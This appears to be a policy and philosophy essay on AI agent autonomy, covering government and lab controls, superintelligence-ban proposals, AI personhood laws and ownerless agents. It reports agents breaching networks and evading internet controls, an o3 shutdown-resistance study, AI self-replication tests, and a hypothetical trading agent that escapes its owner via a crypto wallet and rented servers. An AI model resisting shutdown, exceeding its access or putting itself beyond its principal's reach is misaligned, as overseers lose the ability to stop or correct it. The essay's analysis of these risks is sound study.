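Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterward that they had agreed AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). This goes beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but it is one official's account of a conversation, and he did not define "major military actions". Xinhua reported only that Xi had told Trump the countries should work together to keep AI under human control. The Chinese account also included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*).

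### Laws that already applied

The European Union has the strongest powers over frontier models. Under the AI Act, companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models in the EU must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks that arise from what these models can do. They must also report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 93 also lets the Commission request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

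A voluntary code of practice that supports these duties lists loss of control as one of four systemic risks, alongside cyberattacks, manipulation and weapons of mass destruction. The EU thus treats an uncontrollable AI as a danger that companies must reduce, but its rules for general-purpose models do not require a human to approve an agent's actions.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. The largest developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A model could create such a risk by evading the control of its developer or user. Developers must follow their plans, and they face fines of up to $1 million per violation.

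California also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", usually within 15 days. The Medicare breach would probably not have qualified. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law is therefore unlikely to produce reports of small failures that might be early signs of a large one.

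New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach from January 2027 but shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. The version legislators passed in 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final act relies mainly on disclosure, so New York came closer to a prohibition before the incidents than after them.

### Pauses that companies chose

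The companies restricted their own agents more severely than any government did. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had paused some training for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. That month, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

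In late September, OpenAI went further after an agent in training got past its internet controls. The Associated Press reported that the company paused training of its latest models and would resume only when it was confident it had extra safeguards. Reuters reported that it also shelved the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The pause covered training, testing and other work in which OpenAI's most capable models used software tools, so for a while the company came close to forbidding its best models to act as agents.

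No law required these pauses, and the companies decided when to end them. In February, Anthropic had dropped a formal pledge to stop development if its safeguards were inadequate. It now reserves the right to continue if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor.

The companies paused partly because they faced angry governments and bad publicity, and they may have hoped to avoid stricter rules. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized to the Australian inquiry, described new monitoring that lets staff stop training if a model uses the internet improperly, and said the company would support mandatory reporting. A state can gain some control over companies without passing a law, but only while the companies fear that it will pass one.

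### AI that does AI research

Many rules for AI products apply when a company releases them, but some of the most autonomous work happens before release. Developers use agents to write code, run experiments and help train new models. Anthropic said in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The figure is uncertain because Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

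Using AI agents to develop new AI systems could weaken human direction of those systems before the public has seen them. Suppose a laboratory's agent spends three months designing and training a successor. Even if the agent follows its instructions perfectly, researchers who cannot check most of its work may not know what the successor will do or how to correct it.

California has the clearest rule on how developers use their own models internally. Their published plans must cover catastrophic risks from this use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Developers must also send summaries of their risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. The public does not see these summaries, and the office does not have to approve the internal use.

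The EU's AI Act only partly covers AI that companies use internally. A company that sells a powerful model in Europe must manage its risks, including some that arise during development. But the Act generally excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market. Its recitals also exempt models that a company uses purely internally, as long as that use is not essential to providing a product or service to others and does not affect people's rights. A laboratory that used its best research agent only internally could therefore avoid most of the Act's duties.

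The White House accord covers monitoring during training, but it is voluntary. Australian officials are considering a duty to maintain safety controls at every stage of development, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*.

Britain has no law on frontier AI safety. On 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a committee of MPs, listed weak controls on internal use, training and containment among ten gaps in the country's safeguards in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The government's AI Security Institute tests models only because companies cooperate. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the committee wants a separate regulator that could pause high-risk training and testing, prohibit a model's deployment and suspend services whose risks nobody can control.

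A power to pause training would let a state interrupt AI research inside a laboratory, even if no customer ever used the results. But most leading developers are based in the United States and China, as the committee acknowledges, and a British regulator could not easily stop training there.

### Three proposals for a stricter limit

Some researchers want governments to forbid the most dangerous systems instead of supervising them. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The signatories, who include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, call for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be developed safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports doing so. The statement does not specify who would enforce the ban or how.

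Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the institute, gives a more detailed plan in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He argues that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. A chess program is highly intelligent in this sense and a driverless car is autonomous, but neither is general. The more of these properties a system has, the more strictly he would regulate it. Developers would need approval before combining all three.

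Aguirre would also bar companies from using more than 10²⁷ operations to train a model, or running one at more than 10²⁰ operations a second. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would take about 116 days at full speed to reach the training cap. Governments could enforce the caps through the chips, which would need regular cryptographic permission to keep working. Developers of systems with all three properties would be liable for harm even if they had been careful, and their executives could be personally liable.

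In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and his colleagues propose a technical alternative to agents, a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without acting in it. One part would propose theories to account for the available data, and another would use them to answer questions and estimate how likely each answer is to be true. It would have no goals in the world, so it should have no reason to deceive people or resist being switched off.

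A Scientist AI could also act as a guard for ordinary agents. Before an agent made a payment or ran a program, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and the guard would block it if that probability was too high. The threshold would have to be very low. If the guard allowed actions with a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, an agent that took 10,000 such actions a day would have about a 63% chance of causing at least one disaster within 100 days (1 − e⁻¹, if the risks are independent).

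Bengio's design would not enforce a prohibition, but it could mean that people give up less under one, because they would still have a very capable AI to consult. It has the weakness that Gwern identified in tool AIs. A user could ask the system which action would best achieve a goal, take that action and ask again, and a simple program could automate this. A state that wanted to keep the Scientist AI from becoming an agent would therefore need to control how people used it as well as how its developers built it.

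### Competition, verification and lost benefits

A country that stops developing powerful AI may fall behind one that continues. Supporters of a ban reply that nobody wins a race to build something that nobody can control. As in the two-state example, restraint is worthwhile if the danger is large enough, at least if the rival also holds back. The supporters' reply is sound if they are right about the danger, but it will not persuade a government that doubts the danger. Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

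Verifying a ban would be easier in one respect than checking who controls a nuclear launch. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of chips and a lot of electricity, and only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. The best argument for a cap on computing power is that inspectors could count the chips and measure how much computing they do.

A fixed cap on the computing power used to train a model would weaken over time. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of performance by two-thirds each year, after two years a model trained at the cap would be as capable as one that once needed nine times as much. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap, against opposition from companies that had already bought the chips. Computing power is also a poor measure of autonomy, because the same model can answer questions in one product and act for days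 in another. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, governments cannot reliably recall the copies.

The statement's first condition also poses a problem, because scientists may be unable to agree that superintelligence is safe without building and testing one. Supporters could answer that scientists should therefore study weaker systems for longer. But if that research could never settle the question, the temporary ban would become permanent.

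People could also die if a ban delayed a cure for a serious disease. Aguirre and Bengio reply that tools and narrow systems can provide many of these benefits. The best example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and has helped biologists without choosing its own research. This reply is strong when scientists need answers they can test themselves, but less convincing for work that people want to stop doing, such as a small firm's accounts, because a tool still needs someone to operate it. Britain's MPs calculated that AI could add up to £400 billion to the economy in ten years, but the figure covers AI in general and does not show how much would depend on highly autonomous systems.

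### Whether the incidents changed policy

California, New York and the EU adopted their laws before the incidents, so those laws are not evidence that the incidents changed anything. The Australian parliament created its committee in August, before the public knew about the Medicare breach. But the incidents influenced the committee's recommendations and prompted the rapid review that led to the government's plan for a regulator.

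The new proposals are mostly meant to ensure that someone finds out what an agent has done and can stop it. This makes sense as a response to the Medicare breach, where the main failure was OpenAI's long delay in noticing and reporting it. Requiring approval for every action might have prevented the breach, but it would have made the agent useless for collecting large amounts of data. Governments that want their economies to benefit from agents have a strong reason to choose monitoring instead.

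The incidents were also mild, so governments' restraint in 2026 shows only that a few embarrassing intrusions were not enough to prompt strict limits. Albanese described the consequences of the Medicare breach as minor, and UA.News reports that the agent did not appear to have obtained citizens' personal data. If an agent shut down a hospital or a power grid, governments might set limits that seem excessive today.

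The British committee's proposal would be the largest step so far, because it would let a regulator stop a laboratory's training before anyone outside is harmed. British governments normally reply to such reports within two months, so ministers should say by mid-January 2027 whether they want that power.

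## What would count as a truly autonomous AI

California could order Waymo's cars off its freeways because the company could make them comply. One might infer from cases like this that no AI a government permits is truly autonomous. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

- States will not permit an AI that has no principal.
- An AI that has a principal is not truly autonomous.
- Therefore, no AI that a state permits is truly autonomous.

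The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but whether they are true depends on what "truly autonomous" means.

### When the argument proves nothing

If "truly autonomous" means operational autonomy, the second premise is false. Waymo's cars have a principal and still decide when to brake and change lanes without anyone's approval. States permit this kind of autonomy.

If "truly autonomous" means independent of a principal, the second premise is true by definition, and the conclusion only repeats the first premise. The first premise is also close to true by definition, because a state can normally withdraw an AI's permit, which means that somebody can stop the AI, at least in law. To permit an independent AI, a state would have to give up its power to stop the system, or release one that it knew it could not stop.

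Testing the claim requires specifying what would prove it wrong. One testable version is that no state will knowingly authorize an AI to operate for more than a day while nobody has both the legal right and the practical means to stop it. The word "knowingly" excludes escapes and accidents. The time limit is somewhat arbitrary, but without one, any missile that its crew cannot recall for ten minutes would refute the claim. A law giving an AI an absolute right not to be switched off would refute it, as would a decision to deploy something like the crewless version of Perimeter that Soviet planners rejected.

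### Two scales of agent autonomy

Engineers have ranked machines by autonomy for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea vehicles remotely. More recent scales for AI agents define the highest level differently from one another.

Suppose a retired teacher puts $50,000 in a brokerage account and tells an AI agent to trade with it, earning as much as it can without losing more than a tenth of the money. Feng and colleagues sort agents into five levels by the role left to the user, and the table applies those levels to this agent.

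| Level | The teacher's role | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Operator | She does the trading, and the agent summarizes a company's accounts when she asks |
| 2 | Collaborator | She and the agent agree on a plan and divide the work |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and trades, and asks her which risks she would accept |
| 4 | Approver | The agent trades alone but needs her consent for any order above $5,000 |
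| 5 | Observer | The agent trades alone, and she can only read its log or press an emergency off switch |

Feng and colleagues call a level 5 agent fully autonomous even though its user can turn it off, so on their definition a fully autonomous AI can have a principal. They also count an AI as a "user" if it requests another agent's services, so the user observing a level 5 agent could itself be a machine. Humans would then keep control only if one of them could stop the observing machine.

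In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) rank agents by how much of a program the AI model controls. At the bottom of their scale, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. Higher up, the model chooses which tools to use and when to continue. At the top, it writes and runs new code. They oppose building agents that can do this "beyond predefined constraints", because such agents could use the code to override human control.

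The two scales can classify the same agent very differently. Feng and colleagues' example agent has a tool for running code at every level, including those where the user is closely involved. If the teacher's agent writes and runs a short program to test a trading strategy, it meets the description of the top level of Mitchell and colleagues' scale, even if she approves every trade. Whether it also goes beyond "predefined constraints" depends on what else the program can reach. Coding agents write and run programs every day, so if writing and running code is enough, fully autonomous agents are already common. *Defining AI Agents* uses a stricter definition, under which it reports that none is in operation.

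Mitchell and colleagues are right to worry about agents that can write code, because such an agent might remove its own spending limit. But the ability to escape human control in this way does not show that an agent has done so.

### Governing oneself

Philosophers usually distinguish autonomy from the absence of supervision. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant argued that a will is autonomous when it gives itself the law on which it acts. Kant calls someone who acts only to satisfy a desire "heteronomous", because the desire determines what they do. An autonomous person acts on principles that they could will everyone to follow. A trading agent that pursued profit forever would therefore not be autonomous, even if nobody could stop it, because it would never assess whether profit was worth pursuing.

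The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave a less demanding account in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). People have desires about their own desires. For example, an addict may want a drug and also want not to act on that craving. Frankfurt used the word "wanton" for a creature that does not care which of its desires it acts on, and held that such a creature is not a person.

A programmer could easily give the trading agent a rule that governs its other rules, such as a loss limit that overrides its search for profit. It is much harder to tell whether the agent cares about that rule in Frankfurt's sense. Mitchell and colleagues, who cite his article, doubt that AI agents have genuine agency, since nobody has shown that they have mental states such as beliefs and desires.

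Frankfurt's account also suggests that an AI could be autonomous while obeying a principal. A monk may take a vow of obedience and, on reflection, want to keep it. He governs himself even though the abbot tells him what to do. Engineers would have trained the AI to endorse its obedience, but parents and teachers shape people's values too. A stronger objection is that the monk can change his mind and leave, whereas a developer might retrain an AI that came to reject obedience.

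Another problem with the argument is that states can also stop humans. If that power ruled out autonomy, nobody in a well-run country would be autonomous, but few people would say a citizen lacks autonomy because the police can arrest her.

However, a principal usually has more power over an AI than the law has over a citizen. In a country under the rule of law, a court may imprison people only for breaking a rule that already existed, and the law lets them choose their own purposes. The teacher chose her agent's purpose and can switch it off if it bores her. Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that a slave is unfree even if his master never interferes, because the master could do so at any time. By this reasoning, an off switch compromises an AI's autonomy even if nobody ever uses it.

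But in another of Frankfurt's thought experiments, from 1969, a man called Black wants Jones to do something and will force him if Jones shows any sign of deciding otherwise. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black never intervenes. Frankfurt concluded that Jones is responsible for his action, although he could not have avoided it. An AI that acted for its own reasons, while humans had an off switch they never used, would be in a similar position. Pettit and Frankfurt can both be right, because Pettit is concerned with a person's status and Frankfurt with responsibility for a particular act.

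These comparisons suggest a more plausible second premise. An AI is not autonomous if someone can stop it for any reason, but it may be if the state can stop it only for breaking general laws. A state could then permit a truly autonomous AI without losing control of it, by treating it more like a citizen than a tool.

### One agent under each definition

The table compares the teacher's agent at two times. At first she can revoke its access whenever she likes. Later it moves the money into a cryptocurrency wallet that only it has the key to, rents servers in several countries and ignores her messages. It still tries to earn as much as it can without losing more than a tenth of the money.

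| Definition | While she can revoke its access | After it has put itself out of reach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operational autonomy | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| Goal autonomy | Not autonomous | Not autonomous, because it keeps the goal she set |
| Independence from a principal | Not independent | Independent, if nobody else can stop it |
| EU AI Act | Autonomous to some degree | Autonomous to a greater degree |
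| ISO/IEC | Not autonomous | Arguably autonomous, because it has left its intended domain of use |
| Feng and colleagues | Fully autonomous if she only observes | Beyond the top of the scale, which assumes an off switch |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Fully autonomous if it runs its own code beyond set constraints | Probably fully autonomous |
| Ferreira | Not autonomous, because she holds a mandate | Free of her mandate, but without the owner that Ferreira requires |
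| Kant | Not autonomous | Not autonomous |
| Frankfurt | Autonomous only if it cares which of its aims moves it | The same |

A government would worry far more about the agent after it escaped, but escaping does not make it autonomous in Kant's or Frankfurt's sense. It is more like a machine with a jammed switch than a free person. An AI that chose its own purposes and obeyed the law would be much closer to what these philosophers meant by autonomy, and it might be less dangerous than the escaped agent.

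### What an AI can do and what it may do

Some AI systems can act without direction but are not allowed to. The teacher's agent might be able to invest all $50,000 at once, although its settings require her consent above $5,000. In 2026 OpenAI's agents were able to enter other organisations' computers without permission. Other systems are allowed to do a task but lack the ability to do it well. In 2025 Anthropic let a version of Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The shop lost money, partly because Claude sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them.

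Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates" that would state the highest level at which an agent may operate. A government agency or other third party would issue the certificate for a particular toolset and environment, and the developer would have to renew it if either changed.

Testers would first run the agent on a set of tasks without any help. If it reached the pass mark, they would place it at level 5. If it failed, they would repeat the tasks with more and more human involvement until it passed. The weakness of this test is that it doesn't distinguish an agent that can't do the task from one that can but stops to wait for approval. Both could receive the same level, although a developer might turn the waiting agent into a level 5 agent by changing one setting. Feng and colleagues make the related point that an agent that needs only a simple approval to earn money poses risks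 similar to those of one that needs none.

Whether an AI has permission to act is also separate from whether its action can be undone. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats reversibility as a property of the action, so a cryptocurrency payment is just as hard to reverse whether or not the teacher approved it.

Most AI rules restrict how systems may act, but a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed in September 2026 would ban some systems for their capabilities. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), it would prohibit any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. This would include a system that had always obeyed humans. Such a ban makes sense if nobody can verify in advance that a system will keep obeying,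 but it would also prevent whatever good an obedient system could do.

The bill would also create a federal department that could order dangerous systems disconnected or disabled. It was still in committee when Tom's Guide described it in *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026), and it has little chance of passing in the current Congress.

### Withdrawing the instruction

A practical test of how autonomous a system is would be to withdraw its instruction and watch what it does. For example, the teacher could tell her agent to sell everything and stop trading.

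| What the agent does | What this suggests |
| --- | --- |
| Sells everything and stops | It is human-directed |
| Keeps trading because her message never arrived | It is out of reach, perhaps by accident |
| Keeps trading although it received and processed the message | It resists her while pursuing the goal she gave it |
| Stops trading and starts a project that nobody requested | It has some goal autonomy, even if she can still shut it down |

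This test does not require a theory of machine consciousness, and it distinguishes between resisting instructions and choosing new goals. It treats persistence as evidence of autonomy only if the system received the new instruction and was able to act on it. A naval mine may still explode years after a war has ended, but it is not self-governing, because it cannot receive an instruction to stop.

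A 2025 experiment shows how hard it can be to interpret a model's resistance to shutdown. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave OpenAI's o3 model a series of maths problems and warned that its computer might shut down before it had finished. In 79 of 100 runs, o3 interfered with the shutdown. When the researchers told it to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7 of 100. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then told models clearly that the shutdown took priority over the maths problems, and the resistance disappeared. The models may therefore have been unsure which instruction mattered more. The original result showed at most that o3 put its assigned task first, and gave no evidence that it had adopted a purpose of its own.

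The test has other limits. An agent that recognizes a test might stop during it and resist later, so testers would also need evidence from ordinary use. An obedient system may need time to stop safely, as an autopilot would if it received the order in mid-air. The result also depends on who gives the order. An agent might ignore the teacher but obey the company that runs it, which would show that the company directs it. Before calling a system independent, testers would have to try the order from everyone who might be able to stop it.

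### Laws against AI personhood

The escaped agent controls a wallet but does not own the money in it, because American law does not treat it as a person. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) describes the two leading theories of legal personhood. Under the "orthodox" theory, a legal person is anything that can hold legal rights or duties, which is why a company can be one. Under the "bundle" theory, personhood is a collection of separate rights, duties and abilities, and an entity needs enough of them to be a person. An infant, for example, is a person who can own property and sue through a guardian but is not liable for damage.

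Idaho passed the first law against AI personhood in 2022. Under that law, AI, animals, environmental elements and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood" (Justia, *Personhood Status*, 2023). Utah's 2024 law bars government bodies from granting or recognizing personhood for AI, plants, weather or astronomical objects (Utah Legislature, *Legal personhood restricted*, 2024). In April 2026, Tennessee excluded AI, software and machines from the definition of "person" in its state code (FastDemocracy).

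Counts of these laws differ. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts North Dakota, but Liebman explains that legislators there removed the prohibition before passing the bill. Oklahoma's House voted 94 to 2 for a similar bill, but it does not appear to have become law.

None of these laws limits how long an agent may act by itself. Utah's law applies mainly to the government, according to AGORA's *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)* (2024), so the teacher could let her agent trade there all year. The law might matter more to an agent without an owner. A forum post, *Utah Court Case Over State Law Regarding “Personhood” for Nonhuman Intelligences*, suggests the law could stop an AI from forming a corporation or filing a lawsuit.

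The sponsors have mostly worried about liability. Oklahoma's sponsor wanted to stop companies from blaming car crashes on their AI, according to Kiowa County Press' *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*. A Kentucky legislator has requested a bill for 2027 to stop criminals from blaming AI, as LEX 18's *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility* reports. Tennessee's sponsors also cited AI chief executives and chatbots on election ballots, according to Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026).

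Declaring that AI is not a person doesn't settle who is liable when it has no obvious owner. A Missouri House of Representatives bill deals with this better by defining an AI's owner as anyone who creates, controls, deploys, operates or exercises authority over it. The creator of an escaped agent would still count as its owner, though the authorities would have to find out who that was.

Tony Rost, who wrote the article in The Regulatory Review, objects that these laws have no expiry date and no procedure for reviewing new science. He accepts that no current AI is a strong candidate for consciousness, but wants legislators to have to reconsider the question. He suggests that Oklahoma could have set a ten-year limit. This seems sensible, since a temporary law, while in force, would be just as effective as a permanent one at preventing companies from blaming their software. The Nonhuman Rights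 Project, which campaigns for legal rights for animals, is challenging Utah's law in court as a breach of the separation of powers. The case was pending in June.

Ohio's House Bill 469 would go further than Idaho's and Utah's laws. It would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from being recognized as spouses or acting as company officers, directors or managers, according to the Ohio Legislative Service Commission. The Daily Dot's *Proposed Ohio law would block AI* adds that AI systems could not own property. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page lists three committee hearings in October and November 2025, and no vote.

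The bill's sponsor, Thad Claggett, also chairs that committee. In November 2026 he said that none of its AI bills was ready for a vote, according to News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends*. Any bill the legislature has not passed by the end of its session on 31 December will die (National Law Review, *Ohio Lame Duck Legislative Update*, 2026). Ohio is therefore unlikely to adopt the bill this year, but the bill's failure would not mean that the state had accepted AI personhood.

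### Electronic persons and companies without members

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to explore a legal status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which would be responsible for repairing any damage they caused. Compensation might come from an insurance policy or a fund attached to the robot, so a victim would not have to prove which company had made the mistake.

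In 2018, more than 150 experts in robotics, law and related fields signed an open letter opposing legal personality for robots. A robot with this status but little money could shield its manufacturer from claims, as some American legislators fear. The European Commission did not create the status, and in 2020 the European Parliament itself stated that AI systems have no legal personality. Compulsory insurance can compensate victims without it, as it does under Britain's rules for driverless cars.

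An AI might not need personhood if it could act through a company. The law professor Shawn Bayern described a way to do this in articles published in 2014 and 2015. Someone founds a limited liability company (LLC) as its only member and signs an operating agreement that requires the company to do whatever a program decides. The founder then leaves, and the company has no members. If the company continues to exist, the program can in effect own property, sign contracts and sue in the company's name.

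Legal commentators disagree about whether the company would survive. Under a widely used model law, an LLC dissolves after 90 days without members. Bayern argued that the founder could write the agreement to avoid this. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer, replied in 2018 that Bayern had misread the statutes and that courts would probably reject the result.

Laws against AI personhood may not block this route, because the company would be the legal person. Idaho's law expressly preserves the status of companies and other entities that the state recognized before July 2022. Liebman cites the legal scholar Linda Halsey, who argues that Idaho's ban conflicts with the personhood of corporations operated through AI. She would resolve the conflict by repealing the ban. Ohio's bill would instead prevent AI from managing companies.

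Delaware may provide a better test than either. According to *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026), the state is exploring an entity similar to an LLC that an AI agent would run entirely by itself. If the entity had no human owner and no person could direct the agent, the agent might have no principal in the ordinary sense. Delaware would then have permitted an AI that acted on nobody's behalf, though a court could still stop its business by dissolving the entity and freezing its bank account. That would refute the first premise of the original argument, but not the narrower claim that states will not authorize an AI nobody can stop.

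### Rights as a bargain

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that humans should give some AI systems rights for humans' own protection. They model the conflict between people and a capable AI with different goals as a prisoner's dilemma. People can switch off or retrain the AI at any time, so it has a reason to disable them first, and people who expect this have a reason to attack before it does. Salib and Goldstein propose that AI systems should be able to own property, make contracts and sue for harm, because both sides would then gain more from continuing to trade than from attacking.

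Legal protection could give an AI a reason to keep peace with people, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an AI could either seize something worth 10 and end all cooperation, or earn 1 a year by trading for as long as people keep their side of the deal. If there is a 20% chance each year that people break the deal, trading is worth 5 on average (1 ÷ 0.2), so the AI does better by seizing the 10. If courts protect the AI's property and reduce that chance to 5%, trading is worth 20 on average (1 ÷ 0.05), so the AI does better by trading.

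The bargain depends on the AI continuing to need human courts and customers. An AI that became strong enough to take whatever it wanted would have less reason to trade, and its property could help it become that strong. Hoel and Aguirre argue that granting AI almost any rights, including by allowing companies run only by machines, would lead step by step to humans losing power. They want natural persons to control AI systems, and they want the systems registered and their decisions readable in court so that nobody can use them to avoid liability.

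Corporations have long had similar rights without taking all power from humans. But they have needed human directors and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. A company run only by machines would not need them. Hoel and Aguirre's objection is therefore strongest against ownerless companies. It is weaker against giving an AI a narrow right, such as a claim to payment for its work, if people can still shut it down. But such a right would do little to remove the AI's reason to strike first, which is the problem Salib and Goldstein want to solve.

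### Agents that nobody authorized

An AI could also operate without any state's permission. Someone might copy a freely available model onto a rented server, give it cryptocurrency and leave it to pay its own bills by trading or selling services. If a developer claimed to have done this, the claim would be hard to check, because developers have an incentive to advertise their agents as unstoppable and outsiders could not easily confirm that nobody had kept a password that would let them control the system.

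The United States has tried to prohibit Tornado Cash, software that nobody could switch off. It mixes users' cryptocurrency to make it hard to trace. It runs on Ethereum, a network of thousands of computers, and its developers had given up the power to change its main programs. In August 2022 the Treasury imposed sanctions that banned Americans from using it because criminals had laundered money through it. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its authority because programs that nobody could own or control were not property. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

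Tornado Cash's programs kept running throughout, but the authorities still had some influence over people. Many users stayed away while the sanctions were in force. A Dutch court convicted one of the developers in 2024, and an American jury convicted another on one charge in 2025. Tornado Cash is not AI and makes no decisions, but a ban on ownerless agents would probably work in a similar way, by deterring the people who create them, fund them or do business with them.

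An AI agent would be easier to stop than Tornado Cash in one respect, because running a capable model takes far more computing power than Ethereum can provide. Someone has to supply the chips and electricity, and a government that finds the supplier can order it to disconnect the agent. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute tested the skills an AI would need to copy itself and survive without help. Models at the time could rent servers and write self-spreading programs, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running. Today's models are much more capable, so identity checks may no longer stop them. An agent could also pay a person to pass the checks for it, or move to a country that did not enforce the ban.

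An agent that survives because the authorities cannot find it is truly independent, but no state has permitted it. The testable claim about what states will authorize would still be true, though less reassuring. Alternatively, officials might know which companies host the agent and be able to have it disconnected easily, but leave it alone because it pays its bills and people like its services. That agent would not be independent, since officials could still stop it, but they would be knowingly tolerating an AI without a principal, even if no law allowed it.
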